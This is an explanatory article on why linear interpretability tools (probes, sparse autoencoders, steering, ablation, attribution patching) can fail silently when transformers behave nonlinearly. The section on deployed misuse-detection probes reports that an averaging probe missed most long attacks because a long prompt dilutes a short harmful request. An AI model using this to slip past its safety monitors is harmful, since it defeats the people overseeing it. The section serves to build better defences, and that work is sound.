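# Silent failure of linear interpretability methods when linearity assumptions break

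## What do linear interpretability methods assume, and what is a silent failure?

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Many of its tools are linear, meaning they treat a concept inside the network, such as positive sentiment or harmful intent, as a direction in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers use these tools to detect what a language model is processing, break its internal state into parts that a person can label, and change its behaviour while it runs. The tools need little compute and often work, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. When an assumption fails, the tool will usually still return a number.

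### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer and written h. The length of this list is the dimension of the activation space, and it ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

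Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each block computes a new vector and adds it to a running total, the residual stream, instead of overwriting the activation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this total as the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector with which it enters the network) and the outputs of all previous layers.

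A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the same space. The dot product h·v (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) measures how far h extends along v. If v stands for sentiment, a large positive h·v should go with cheerful text and a large negative one with gloomy text. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts in this way. Its strong form covers all concepts, and its weak form only some. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They list published counterexamples to the strong form and found that a substantial share of the literature assumes linearity to justify its tools.

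The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is the difference of means. A researcher averages the activations on examples that show the concept and subtracts the average on examples that do not, which gives v = μ₊ − μ₋. Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate the method with code safety, where μ₊ is the average over safe prompts and μ₋ the average over malicious ones. The result depends on which examples form the second set. For sentiment, *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes positive text minus negative text from positive text minus neutral text, and the two vectors can point in different directions. Subtracting the averages produces a vector whether or not the concept lies along a line, so the method does not test the linearity assumption.

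### The four methods

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts whether a concept is present from an activation h. It computes w·h + b, where w assigns a fixed weight to each coordinate of h and b is an offset, and predicts that the concept is present if the result is above zero. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. The boundary between the two predictions is always flat.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active parts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation reads:

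z = ReLU(Eh + e),  ĥ = Dz + c,  loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix E and adds an offset, and ReLU sets every negative result to zero. The entries of z are the latents. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one column of D for each latent. Training lowers the squared reconstruction error and, through the λ term, the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Some variants, such as TopK, drop the λ term and keep only the k largest latents. SAEs use many directions. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, or 32 for every dimension of the activation.

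Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, replacing each activation h with h + αv. Every activation shifts by the same amount in the same direction, regardless of its original value. The magnitude of α sets the size of the shift, and a negative α reverses its direction.

Projection ablation replaces h with h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1. This removes the activation's entire component along v. For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2.6, so the edit subtracts (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with v is zero. Reversing the sign of v doesn't change the result, as *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) points out, so the researcher doesn't need to know which way v should point. Later layers can write the component back after a single edit, so an experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction from layer 40 and projected it out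 at all 80 layers of the model.

### Three uses of linearity

A function f is linear if it meets two conditions. The first is proportionality, f(ah) = a·f(h), which means that scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. The second is additivity, f(g + h) = f(g) + f(h), which means that the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. A fixed offset, such as the b in a probe, makes a function affine rather than linear, but changes in its output are still linear in changes in its input, and interpretability researchers generally call such functions linear too.

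A smooth function can be nearly linear over a short range and far from linear over a long one. For example, f(x) = x² has slope 6 at x = 3. A step of 0.1 from there raises f by 0.61, close to the linear prediction of 0.60. But a step of 3 raises f by 27, compared with a prediction of 18, and a step of −6 leaves it unchanged, compared with a predicted decrease of 36. Someone who tested only small steps would see an excellent fit, but that fit wouldn't show whether the predictions hold for large steps.

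Interpretability methods rely on three linearity assumptions, and one can hold where another fails. One is linear encoding, which means that a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates recovers the value of a concept. This assumption can fail even in a network that performs its task accurately. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, with a non-linear output stage instead of the usual linear one. The output stage reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other training runs, the network happened to arrange its numbers in a regular circular pattern, and the probe succeeded. Saurez and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers have to store features in linear form because their output stage is linear. But their theorem covers only features that a linear map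 can recover, so it can't be used to determine whether a given concept is one of them.

Linear response is the assumption that doubling a change to an activation doubles its effect on the output, and that two changes made together have the sum of their separate effects. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". John Hewitt, in the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, accepts that the stream is a sum but argues that little follows from this. If someone adds v at one layer, every later block receives a different input and so adds a different output, and the MLP blocks and normalisation steps do not respond linearly to their inputs. The final state is the old one plus v plus further changes that have no simple relation to v. Hewitt agrees that additive edits often work, but he regards this as an experimental result that the architecture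 does not guarantee.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the raw scores for the next token are an exact linear function of α. The final step, softmax, turns these scores into probabilities, and this alone breaks proportionality. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens that belong to it, so there is a range of values of α where steering works as intended. These predictions held in tests on eleven language models.

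SAEs assume sparse additive decomposition, which means that an activation is a sum of a few scaled directions from a fixed list. This assumption describes the whole activation, whereas linear encoding concerns a single concept. Even when it holds, the parts are not easy to read, because the directions overlap. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a list of 73,728 directions cannot all be perpendicular, and an activation's dot product with one direction includes contributions from others. The encoder's cut-off at zero helps to suppress those contributions.

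| Method | Linear encoding | Linear response | Sparse additive decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, roughly, for each latent | Only if someone edits latents to change the output | Yes |
| Steering | Yes, along v | Yes, over the doses in use | No |
| Projection ablation | Yes, and along v alone | Only to read the effect as the concept's share of a behaviour | No |

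### Loud and silent failure

Some failures are loud, meaning they are obvious from the output. In an example from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), a model steered towards sadness with a difference-of-means vector wrote fluent, relevant text at a steering factor of 0.4 and repetitive, incoherent text at 0.6. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, measured a similar breakdown with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder for a language model to predict. When Jeong raised the steering strength tenfold in the base version of Llama-3.2 3B, perplexity rose from 14.9 to 1,869.8.

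A silent failure is a wrong answer that a method's usual quality measures do not detect. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes faulty measurements that "return a plausible number instead of an error". Whether a failure is silent depends as much on the measure as on the method. Jeong also steered the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3 1B, and at high strength the Gemma-3 models' text collapsed into repeated words ("contentment contentment"). Perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6 because repetition is easy to predict. A person reading the text would notice the problem, but a pipeline that relied on perplexity to detect failures would record an improvement. *Steering at the Source* (2026) likewise reports that steered models lost coherence in ways that declines in knowledge and fluency scores did not predict.

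Probes are usually scored by accuracy on held-out examples or by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Both measure how well a weighted sum separates the test examples. Researchers often want to conclude that the model also relies on the concept. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and a probe gives evidence only about formation. A probe can therefore be highly accurate even when the model doesn't rely on the concept. A low score can also mislead. In the division network, the probe's accuracy is 20%, but the network answers correctly 95% of the time, so a researcher who concluded that the information was missing would be wrong.

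Researchers usually score an SAE by variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. High-variance directions dominate that ratio. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but left unexplained 33.0% of the variance outside one dominant direction. That direction comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. The SAEs reconstructed it almost perfectly, so the overall score stayed high despite the large error elsewhere. If the dominant direction holds a share s of the variance, the overall score understates the error elsewhere by a factor of about 1/(1 − s), which is roughly 890 for this model.

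An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200, so the activations were sparse sums by construction. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as happens in real models, all four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK recovered 99.9% in an easier setting where every direction was equally common. But a researcher studying a real model has no list of true directions to compare against, and explained variance did not distinguish TopK from the designs that recovered far fewer.

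Researchers judge both steering and ablation by the change in behaviour, which careful studies compare with the effect of a random direction. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, removing a sentiment direction lowered the accuracy of sentiment classification in three language models, while removing random directions did not. This is decent evidence that the direction matters, but weaker evidence about how it matters. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablation cut the number of runs in which a model derailed from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one split of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. The paper concludes that the direction carries most of the behaviour. However, the same drop could occur if the edit damaged something else on which derailing depends, and comparison with a random direction would not necessarily reveal that. A steering effect found at one strength may also level off or reverse at the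 next.

### Probes in deployed systems

Companies already use probes to screen for misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their findings informed a deployment in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. The design they selected adds an MLP and an attention step, so it is not purely linear. Their plain linear probe raised false alarms on 0.5% of long harmless prompts, but it missed 99.13% of long attacks, compared with 13.69% of short ones. It missed them because it averages its scores over every token, which dilutes a brief harmful request in a long prompt, and not because its readout is linear. A linear probe that instead scored each prompt by the highest value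 of a running average missed 1.73% of long attacks, but raised false alarms on 13.55% of long harmless prompts. Anthropic tested a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 as a possible first-stage filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). At Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues chose a small non-linear probe and built it into the software that serves the company's model, as described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026).

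## Which concepts do networks store as straight directions, and which do they not?

How often a linear tool misleads depends first on how often networks store concepts along straight directions. Researchers have found such directions for many concepts, including the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places. They have also found concepts that networks store on curves, and some relations for which they could find no linear map. Researchers disagree about how widely networks store concepts linearly, partly because they use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims.

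### Versions of the hypothesis

The current wording comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which defines a representation as linear if each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ and the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. A feature is a property of the input, such as a dog's snout in a photograph. The network may need many non-linear steps to compute the values xᵢ, but the activation must be linear in those values. There can be more features than dimensions, which is called superposition, because a high-dimensional space has room for many more almost perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

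They add that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", and they leave the definition of a feature open. Without a settled definition, no experiment can refute the claim, because a defender can always reply that a property without a direction is not a feature.

Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, distinguished the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks store all features as directions, from the weak form, that they store some features this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, which Smith considered speculative. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. Smith called the weak form well supported, but later explained that this meant little more than that researchers can often find examples. As Lee and colleagues point out, the weak form is harder to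 test. A counterexample doesn't refute it, since that feature may not be one of those stored as directions, and confirming a direction for one feature provides no evidence about another.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the claim specific to one concept at a time. They define a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as man/woman and king/queen for gender. Park and colleagues then distinguish three forms:

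- In the subspace form, the differences between the paired vectors all point the same way, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- In the measurement form, a linear probe on the activation predicts the concept, for example whether the next word will be French or English.
- In the intervention form, adding a vector to the activation for "He is the" shifts the prediction from "king" to "queen" and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

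All three can be refuted once someone names the concept, the model and the word pairs. Lee and colleagues report that in Llama 2 7B, the tests supported directions for gender, translation and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. However, the definition covers only concepts that have a counterpart. Anthropic found an SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, but the bridge has no natural counterpart, so the definition doesn't cover it.

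### Probe directions and steering directions

Park and colleagues proved that the three forms agree, but only if one measures angles with a special inner product (a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines length and angle) instead of the ordinary dot product. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why it is necessary to choose an inner product. Suppose an engineer doubles the first coordinate of every activation and adjusts the next layer's weights to undo the change, so the outputs stay the same. A steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because it is a displacement and stretches with the space. A probe with weights (1, 1) needs new weights of (0.5, 1) to return the same score as before. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the probe's weights therefore falls from 1 to 0.8.

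So a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. The problem is most severe inside attention, where the dot products of query and key vectors determine how much one token draws on another. Yao and colleagues show that in the standard design, any invertible linear change to the queries leaves the model's output intact if the keys change to match. The angle between two query directions or two key directions therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

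Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, found a related gap between storing features and reading them linearly. Suppose there are m possible features, at most k are active at once, and the activation is exactly the sum of the active features' directions. A non-linear decoder can recover every feature if the activation has on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions, but a linear decoder needs roughly k² times a logarithmic factor. When the number of dimensions falls between these two requirements, sparse additive decomposition holds but linear encoding fails, because the other active features interfere too much with the probe's reading. The gap remains even if the probe has an offset and an activation function.

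This weakens one of the arguments in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which assumes that features stored as directions are automatically "linearly accessible" to the next layer. Garg and colleagues also show that the directions of unrelated features need not be perpendicular. A probe for "cat" has to be nearly perpendicular to the direction that stores "happy", but the directions that store "cat" and "happy" can overlap heavily if the probe points in a different direction from the one that stores "cat".

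### Why networks might use straight directions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave reasons to expect networks to store features as directions, mostly based on efficiency. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs before it applies its activation function, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step, whereas a feature stored on a curve may take several layers to read. Directions may also help a network generalise to inputs far from its training examples. Elhage and colleagues describe the inefficiency of the alternatives as an intuition.

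At the output of a language model there is something closer to a proof. Write h for the activation that enters the last matrix and u(y) for that matrix's vector for token y. The score of each token is h·u(y), and softmax makes its probability proportional to exp(h·u(y)). The normalising constant is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u(queen) − u(king))

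The log-odds between any two tokens are thus an exactly linear function of h. A gender direction would also require u(queen) − u(king) to be parallel to u(woman) − u(man) and to the differences for the other pairs, which softmax does not guarantee.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) suggest why networks might store concepts as straight directions. They model language as a set of yes-or-no concepts. For example, the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word concerns royalty but leaves gender open, so gender decides between "king" and "queen". One of their results assumes that the model has learned the same odds for a concept in every context that leaves it open. The difference vectors for that concept must then be parallel, apart from their components in a subspace that the theorem ignores.

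Another result comes from analysing training and does not need that assumption. When a context determines the value of a concept, the model has to push the probability of the wrong token towards zero, which is in effect a two-way classification problem. Gradient descent then converges on the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The problem is the same for every word pair for the concept, so all the difference vectors turn towards the same direction as training continues. The proof holds the context vectors fixed and treats only this part of the training problem. Simulations produced the predicted linear structure, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed some further predictions in Llama 2. But the theory covers concepts that are either on or off, which can differ in only one way, so little follows from it about a concept with seven values in a cycle.

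A more serious limit is that these theorems, and those of Park and colleagues, cover only the last layer. Researchers mostly probe and steer in the middle layers, where the linear structure they find is usually clearest. Lee and colleagues cite a study of hallucination, sycophancy and four other traits in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Several of the known non-linear representations come from the last layer. The theory therefore applies where linear structure is less clear in practice, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

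Saurez and colleagues try to extend the argument to earlier layers. They observe that attention multiplies activations by fixed matrices, so the middle of the network also contains linear readers. If such a reader computes w·h and returns the same value for two contexts, the difference between the two activations must be perpendicular to w. Whatever the reader uses must then lie in a subspace that depends on w and not on the context. They assume that a linear reader can recover the feature, and the subspace can still have more than one dimension. A feature with K values can take up to K − 1 dimensions, which means a single direction for a yes-or-no feature but up to six dimensions for the days of the week. They leave open when the subspace shrinks to a line, and they accept that features acting through queries and keys may not follow the rule.

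Their experiments suggest that the answer varies by concept. They took the activation for a class name, such as "France", as a direction and used it, without any training, to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head for each task reached 84% on six classes of animal and 83% on five countries, but only 52% on six emotions. Guessing would give 17–20%. A typical head would do worse than these best heads.

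In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt objects to a looser argument, which infers that a network is linear from the fact that each block adds its output to the residual stream. Hewitt notes that the final state of a network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last and zero on the rest. The argument would therefore imply that every network is linear.

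This weakens some arguments more than others. Hewitt grants that predictions are log-linear in the last layer, so the results of Park and of Jiang still hold. The argument of Saurez and colleagues is more vulnerable. A normalisation step before attention rescales each activation by an amount that depends on the whole vector, but they treat attention as a linear reader of the residual stream. The rescaling can't change the sign of w·h, so a yes-or-no reading can still work, but the size of the reading is no longer proportional to what the stream contained. Hewitt suggests that residual connections may just make it easier for gradient descent to find functions on which additive edits work. In that case, networks acquire linearity in training, and may do so for some concepts and not others.

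In a 2025 study that Lee and colleagues describe, Merullo and colleagues tested whether a linear map could take a model's activation for a subject, such as a country, to its activation for a related object, such as the capital. Such maps tended to exist when the subject and object often appeared together in the training data, but not when they rarely did. No good map existed for companies and their chief executives, although earlier work had found that models learn that relation well too. It is unclear whether frequency causes the linear structure or is only correlated with it.

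### Circles, helices and layered magnitudes

Lee and colleagues collected examples of both kinds. Some of them are:

| Concept | Geometry | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Direction | GPT-2 small, Pythia |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Directions | Llama 2, Pythia |
| Liberal or conservative perspective | Direction | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B |
| Days of the week, months of the year | Circle | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
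| Numbers in two-digit addition | Helix | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Elements of the periodic table | Spiral | Llama 3 70B |
| Position of a token in a sequence | Layered magnitudes | GRU (a recurrent network) |

Engels and colleagues found circular representations of days and months in language models. Days and months repeat, and a circle keeps Sunday next to Monday, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. In an idealised version with radius 1, day k sits at an angle of k × 360/7 degrees, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. Moving from one day to the next is then a rotation, which no fixed vector can reproduce for every day. Suppose Monday is at 0° and a researcher takes the vector from Monday to Tuesday to mean "one day later". The vector works for Monday, but adding it to Thursday, at 154°, gives a point at 136° instead of Friday's 206°.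 That point is back towards Wednesday and well outside the circle, 1.76 from its centre.

A linear probe might not reveal that a network stores the days of the week in a circle. If the days sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, a straight line can separate any one corner from the other six, so seven probes, one per day, could all be perfectly accurate. An SAE may also divide the circle among several latents. High accuracy for "is it Thursday?" therefore doesn't mean that Thursday has its own direction that a researcher can remove without disturbing the other days.

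Whether the circle refutes the hypothesis depends on the version. Lee and colleagues count it against the strong form. Yao and colleagues regard it as compatible with linearity, since a feature can occupy a plane as well as a line, and any invertible linear change of coordinates maps planes to planes. Both groups agree that the computation uses a two-dimensional structure that no single direction can capture. One could also defend the strong form by treating the sine and cosine as the real features. The choice of interpretation makes little practical difference to someone who works with one vector at a time, because a method that assumes a single direction per concept will go wrong either way.

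The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers combines a line with a circle. In a simple helix that repeats every ten, the number n has one coordinate that grows in proportion to n and two that trace a circle according to its last digit, so 27 and 37 sit at the same angle but at different heights. A linear probe trained to estimate a number's size would find the straight coordinate and score well, but its score would not show that the network also stores the last digit separately. Steering along the probe's direction would change the height but not the angle, so the activation would usually move off the helix and no longer correspond to a number.

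Csordás and colleagues found gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state forward, that encode a token's position in the size of a vector rather than its direction. Similarly, the decimal 0.372 is a weighted sum of its digits (3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.001), but no fixed multiplier returns the middle digit of every such number. Recovering the 7 requires removing the 3 first, which is a non-linear step. This is an extreme case of the gap that Garg and colleagues describe between storing features linearly and reading them linearly. The evidence comes from recurrent networks, so it shows that training can produce such a code but not that transformers use one.

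Some of a network's abilities may not depend on any stored quantity. Smith borrows the idea of a tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and gives the example of a chess program that always moves its knights legally. The program could look up an explicit rule, but the behaviour could also come from many small circuits, none of which holds the rule. In that case there would be no geometry to find, straight or curved. Smith offers this as a possibility and does not identify a case in a language model.

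### When the wrong variable makes a representation look curved

A concept can also look non-linear because of the variable the researcher chose. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on game records of Othello, a board game in which one player has black stones and the other has white. Nanda and colleagues (2023), whose results Lee and colleagues summarise, trained linear probes to read the state of the board from the model's activations. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a non-linear representation. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes at the fourth layer reached 99%.

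The black/white and mine/yours labels describe the same stones, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. But the conversion isn't linear. Let m be +1 for my stone and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A stone is black when m and t have the same sign, so that their product is +1. On a plot of m against t, the black cases occupy two opposite corners of a square and the white cases the other two. No straight line separates them. A line can get at most three corners right, which gives 75% accuracy if all four are equally common. So a linear probe for colour will still fail on a network that stores both m and t along perfectly straight directions.

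A researcher who had tried only the labels black and white would have drawn a false conclusion from a sound measurement. However, someone determined to defend the strong form of the linearity hypothesis can keep relabelling until a direction appears. The Othello case is convincing because the new variable is simpler for the task (the rules are the same for both players, so the network can treat every move alike) and needs no more labels than the old one. Relabelling doesn't work for the circle of days, because it can't put seven days in a cycle onto one line without separating two neighbours.

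### How researchers use the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues sorted papers by the role the hypothesis plays in each. They list 38 that use it as a working assumption, 11 that report supporting examples, 6 that report counterexamples, and only one that examines when linear representations arise.

Later papers also tend to cite supporting examples from settings different from their own. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the problems in one collection of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") but under 30% in a larger one, so changing the dataset alone can reverse the conclusion. Studies can also use the same label for different concepts. "Gender" has meant the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and biased assumptions about nurses in another. Lee and colleagues argue that findings aren't guaranteed to transfer between layers or models, not that they never do, and propose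 that each claim should name its model, layer, feature and dataset. If a paper omits these details, its measurements are still valid for the model it studied, but the earlier work it cites may not support its choice of method.

The imbalance also makes it hard to say what share of concepts is linear. The blog post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* collects informal evidence for a high share, such as that averaging the weights of separately fine-tuned models can produce a model that works. Its author guessed in the comments that networks are about 90% linear in how they represent features, but called the number completely uncalibrated. The main reason for doubt, which the post also mentions, is that researchers may find linear features because those are the ones their tools can detect. Researchers using other tools have sometimes found more structure. For example, in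 a 2021 study cited by Lee and colleagues, White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones.

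## How far do activation functions, softmax and normalisation bend a linear estimate?

Even when a network stores a concept along a single direction, it may not respond in proportion to changes along that direction. The activation functions in a transformer's MLP blocks, the softmax in its attention blocks, and the normalisation that usually precedes both kinds of block all cause this. The best evidence on the size of the resulting errors comes from attribution patching, because researchers can compare its linear estimates with exact results from the experiment it approximates.

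### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures how much a component of a model matters for a behaviour. The component may be a neuron in an MLP block, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within an attention block), or the whole residual stream at one token. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one detail. A common task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", and pairs each with a version that has different names in some positions. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the component's activation a with its value from the other prompt, a + δ, and lets the later layers recompute. The effect is the change in a score M, such as the log-probability of "Mary":

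exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Each component needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a much cheaper estimate based on the gradient ∇M, which lists the slope of M with respect to each coordinate of a:

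estimated effect = ∇M · δ

This first-order Taylor expansion uses the slope at the starting point and doesn't account for how the slope changes on the way to a + δ. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once.

### Activation functions

GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, use an activation function called GELU:

GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), with slope Φ(x) + x·φ(x)

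Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. GELU returns almost exactly x for large positive inputs and almost zero for large negative ones. In between it dips slightly below zero, so its slope is negative at some inputs, such as x = −1.

Suppose a patch moves a neuron's input from −1 to 2. The output rises from −0.16 to 1.95, a change of +2.11. The slope at −1 is −0.083, so the linear estimate is 3 × −0.083 = −0.25. A researcher who relied on this estimate would conclude that the patch slightly suppresses a neuron that it actually switches on.

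### Softmax

In an attention head, softmax turns the dot products of queries and keys, called attention scores, into weights that sum to one. With only two keys, the weight on one of them depends only on the gap g between their scores:

s = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), with slope s(1 − s)

At a gap of 6, the head puts a weight of 0.998 on the favoured key, and the slope is only 0.0025. If a patch moves the gap to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, about 45 times too small. Softmax is saturated at the starting point, so small changes in the scores have almost no effect there, and the gradient does not indicate the effect of a large change.

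Softmax can also hide a component's importance from exact patching. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient of an output z with respect to the attention score of token j:

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

In this formula, gₖ is the change in z per unit of extra attention to token k. If the tokens that receive most of the attention carry the same information, the differences gⱼ − gₖ are close to zero, and so is the gradient. In their example, two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, while a third has a weight of 0 and a value of 0. Removing either of the first two leaves the output at 1, because softmax shifts the weight to the other. Removing both lowers the output to 0. For each of these two tokens, the linear estimate and the exact effect of removing it are both zero.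 The error comes from adding the estimates, which gives a joint effect of zero instead of a drop of 1.

Multiplying queries by keys causes a further error when the model computes both from the same activation. Edin and colleagues give the example of an activation X = 3 with a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, whose product is 180. Setting X to zero reduces the product by 180. The gradient-based estimate of this reduction is 360, because it adds the contributions through the query and the key, each calculated with the other held at its full value.

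### Normalisation

LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT-2, divides each activation by a measure of its own size:

LayerNorm(x) = γ·(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of x, and γ and β are learned parameters with a separate value for each coordinate. Only the division is a problem for linear methods, because σ depends on the whole vector. RMSNorm, a common alternative, doesn't subtract the mean but keeps the division.

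A simplified version of normalisation divides a two-dimensional vector by its length. Suppose component A writes (3, 0) to the residual stream and component B writes (0, 4). Their sum, (3, 4), has length 5, so normalisation turns it into (0.6, 0.8). Without A, the sum is (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1). Removing A raises the second coordinate from 0.8 to 1, although A wrote nothing to that coordinate and B's output did not change. Each component's effect therefore depends on what all the others have written. The same division also limits the effect of a very large steering vector.

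The gradient gives a poor estimate when a patch turns the vector through a large angle. Replacing (3, 4) with (4, −3), which also has length 5, raises the first normalised coordinate by 0.2, but the gradient at (3, 4) predicts a rise of 0.8. Researchers often avoid this error by treating the divisor as a constant, as in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). In this example a constant divisor gives exactly the right answer, 1/5 = 0.2, because the length has not changed. It gives the wrong answer when the length does change, as it did when A was absent. Kramár and colleagues report that Nanda recommends a constant divisor for patches to large components, where the old and new activations tend to have similar lengths but may point in different directions.

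| Change | True effect | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GELU output, input from −1 to 2 | +2.11 | −0.25 |
| GELU output, input from 2 to −1 | −2.11 | −3.26 |
| Attention weight, score gap from 6 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| Attention weight, score gap from −2 to 6 | +0.88 | +0.84 |
| First normalised coordinate, (3, 4) to (4, −3) | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| First normalised coordinate, (4, −3) to (3, 4) | −0.20 | +0.60 |

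Each pair of rows covers the same two points in opposite directions. The attention estimate is nearly useless in one direction and within 5% of the true value in the other, so its accuracy can depend on which of the two prompts the researcher starts from.

### How well the estimates match exact patching

These examples involve large changes to a single operation. In a real model, many patches are small, and a component's effect passes through many later operations. The errors from those operations may add up or cancel, so only a comparison with exact patching can show how accurate the estimates are.

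*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) made this comparison for a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions, scoring the connections between components rather than the components themselves. A straight-line fit between the two sets of scores accounted for only 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27), and its slope suggested that attribution patching overestimated effects by about a factor of two. The model has no MLP blocks, so activation functions can't explain the mismatch. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved one badly estimated connection from its old value to its new one, the effect grew quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope overestimated the total effect.

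Yet the same scores were good at finding circuits, the small sets of connections responsible for a task. On two of three tasks, they recovered previously known circuits better than a slower method based on exact patching did. Choosing which connections to keep requires only a rough ranking, which can be useful even if the scores are off by a factor of two. It was therefore hard to tell from the benchmark results that the individual estimates were poor.

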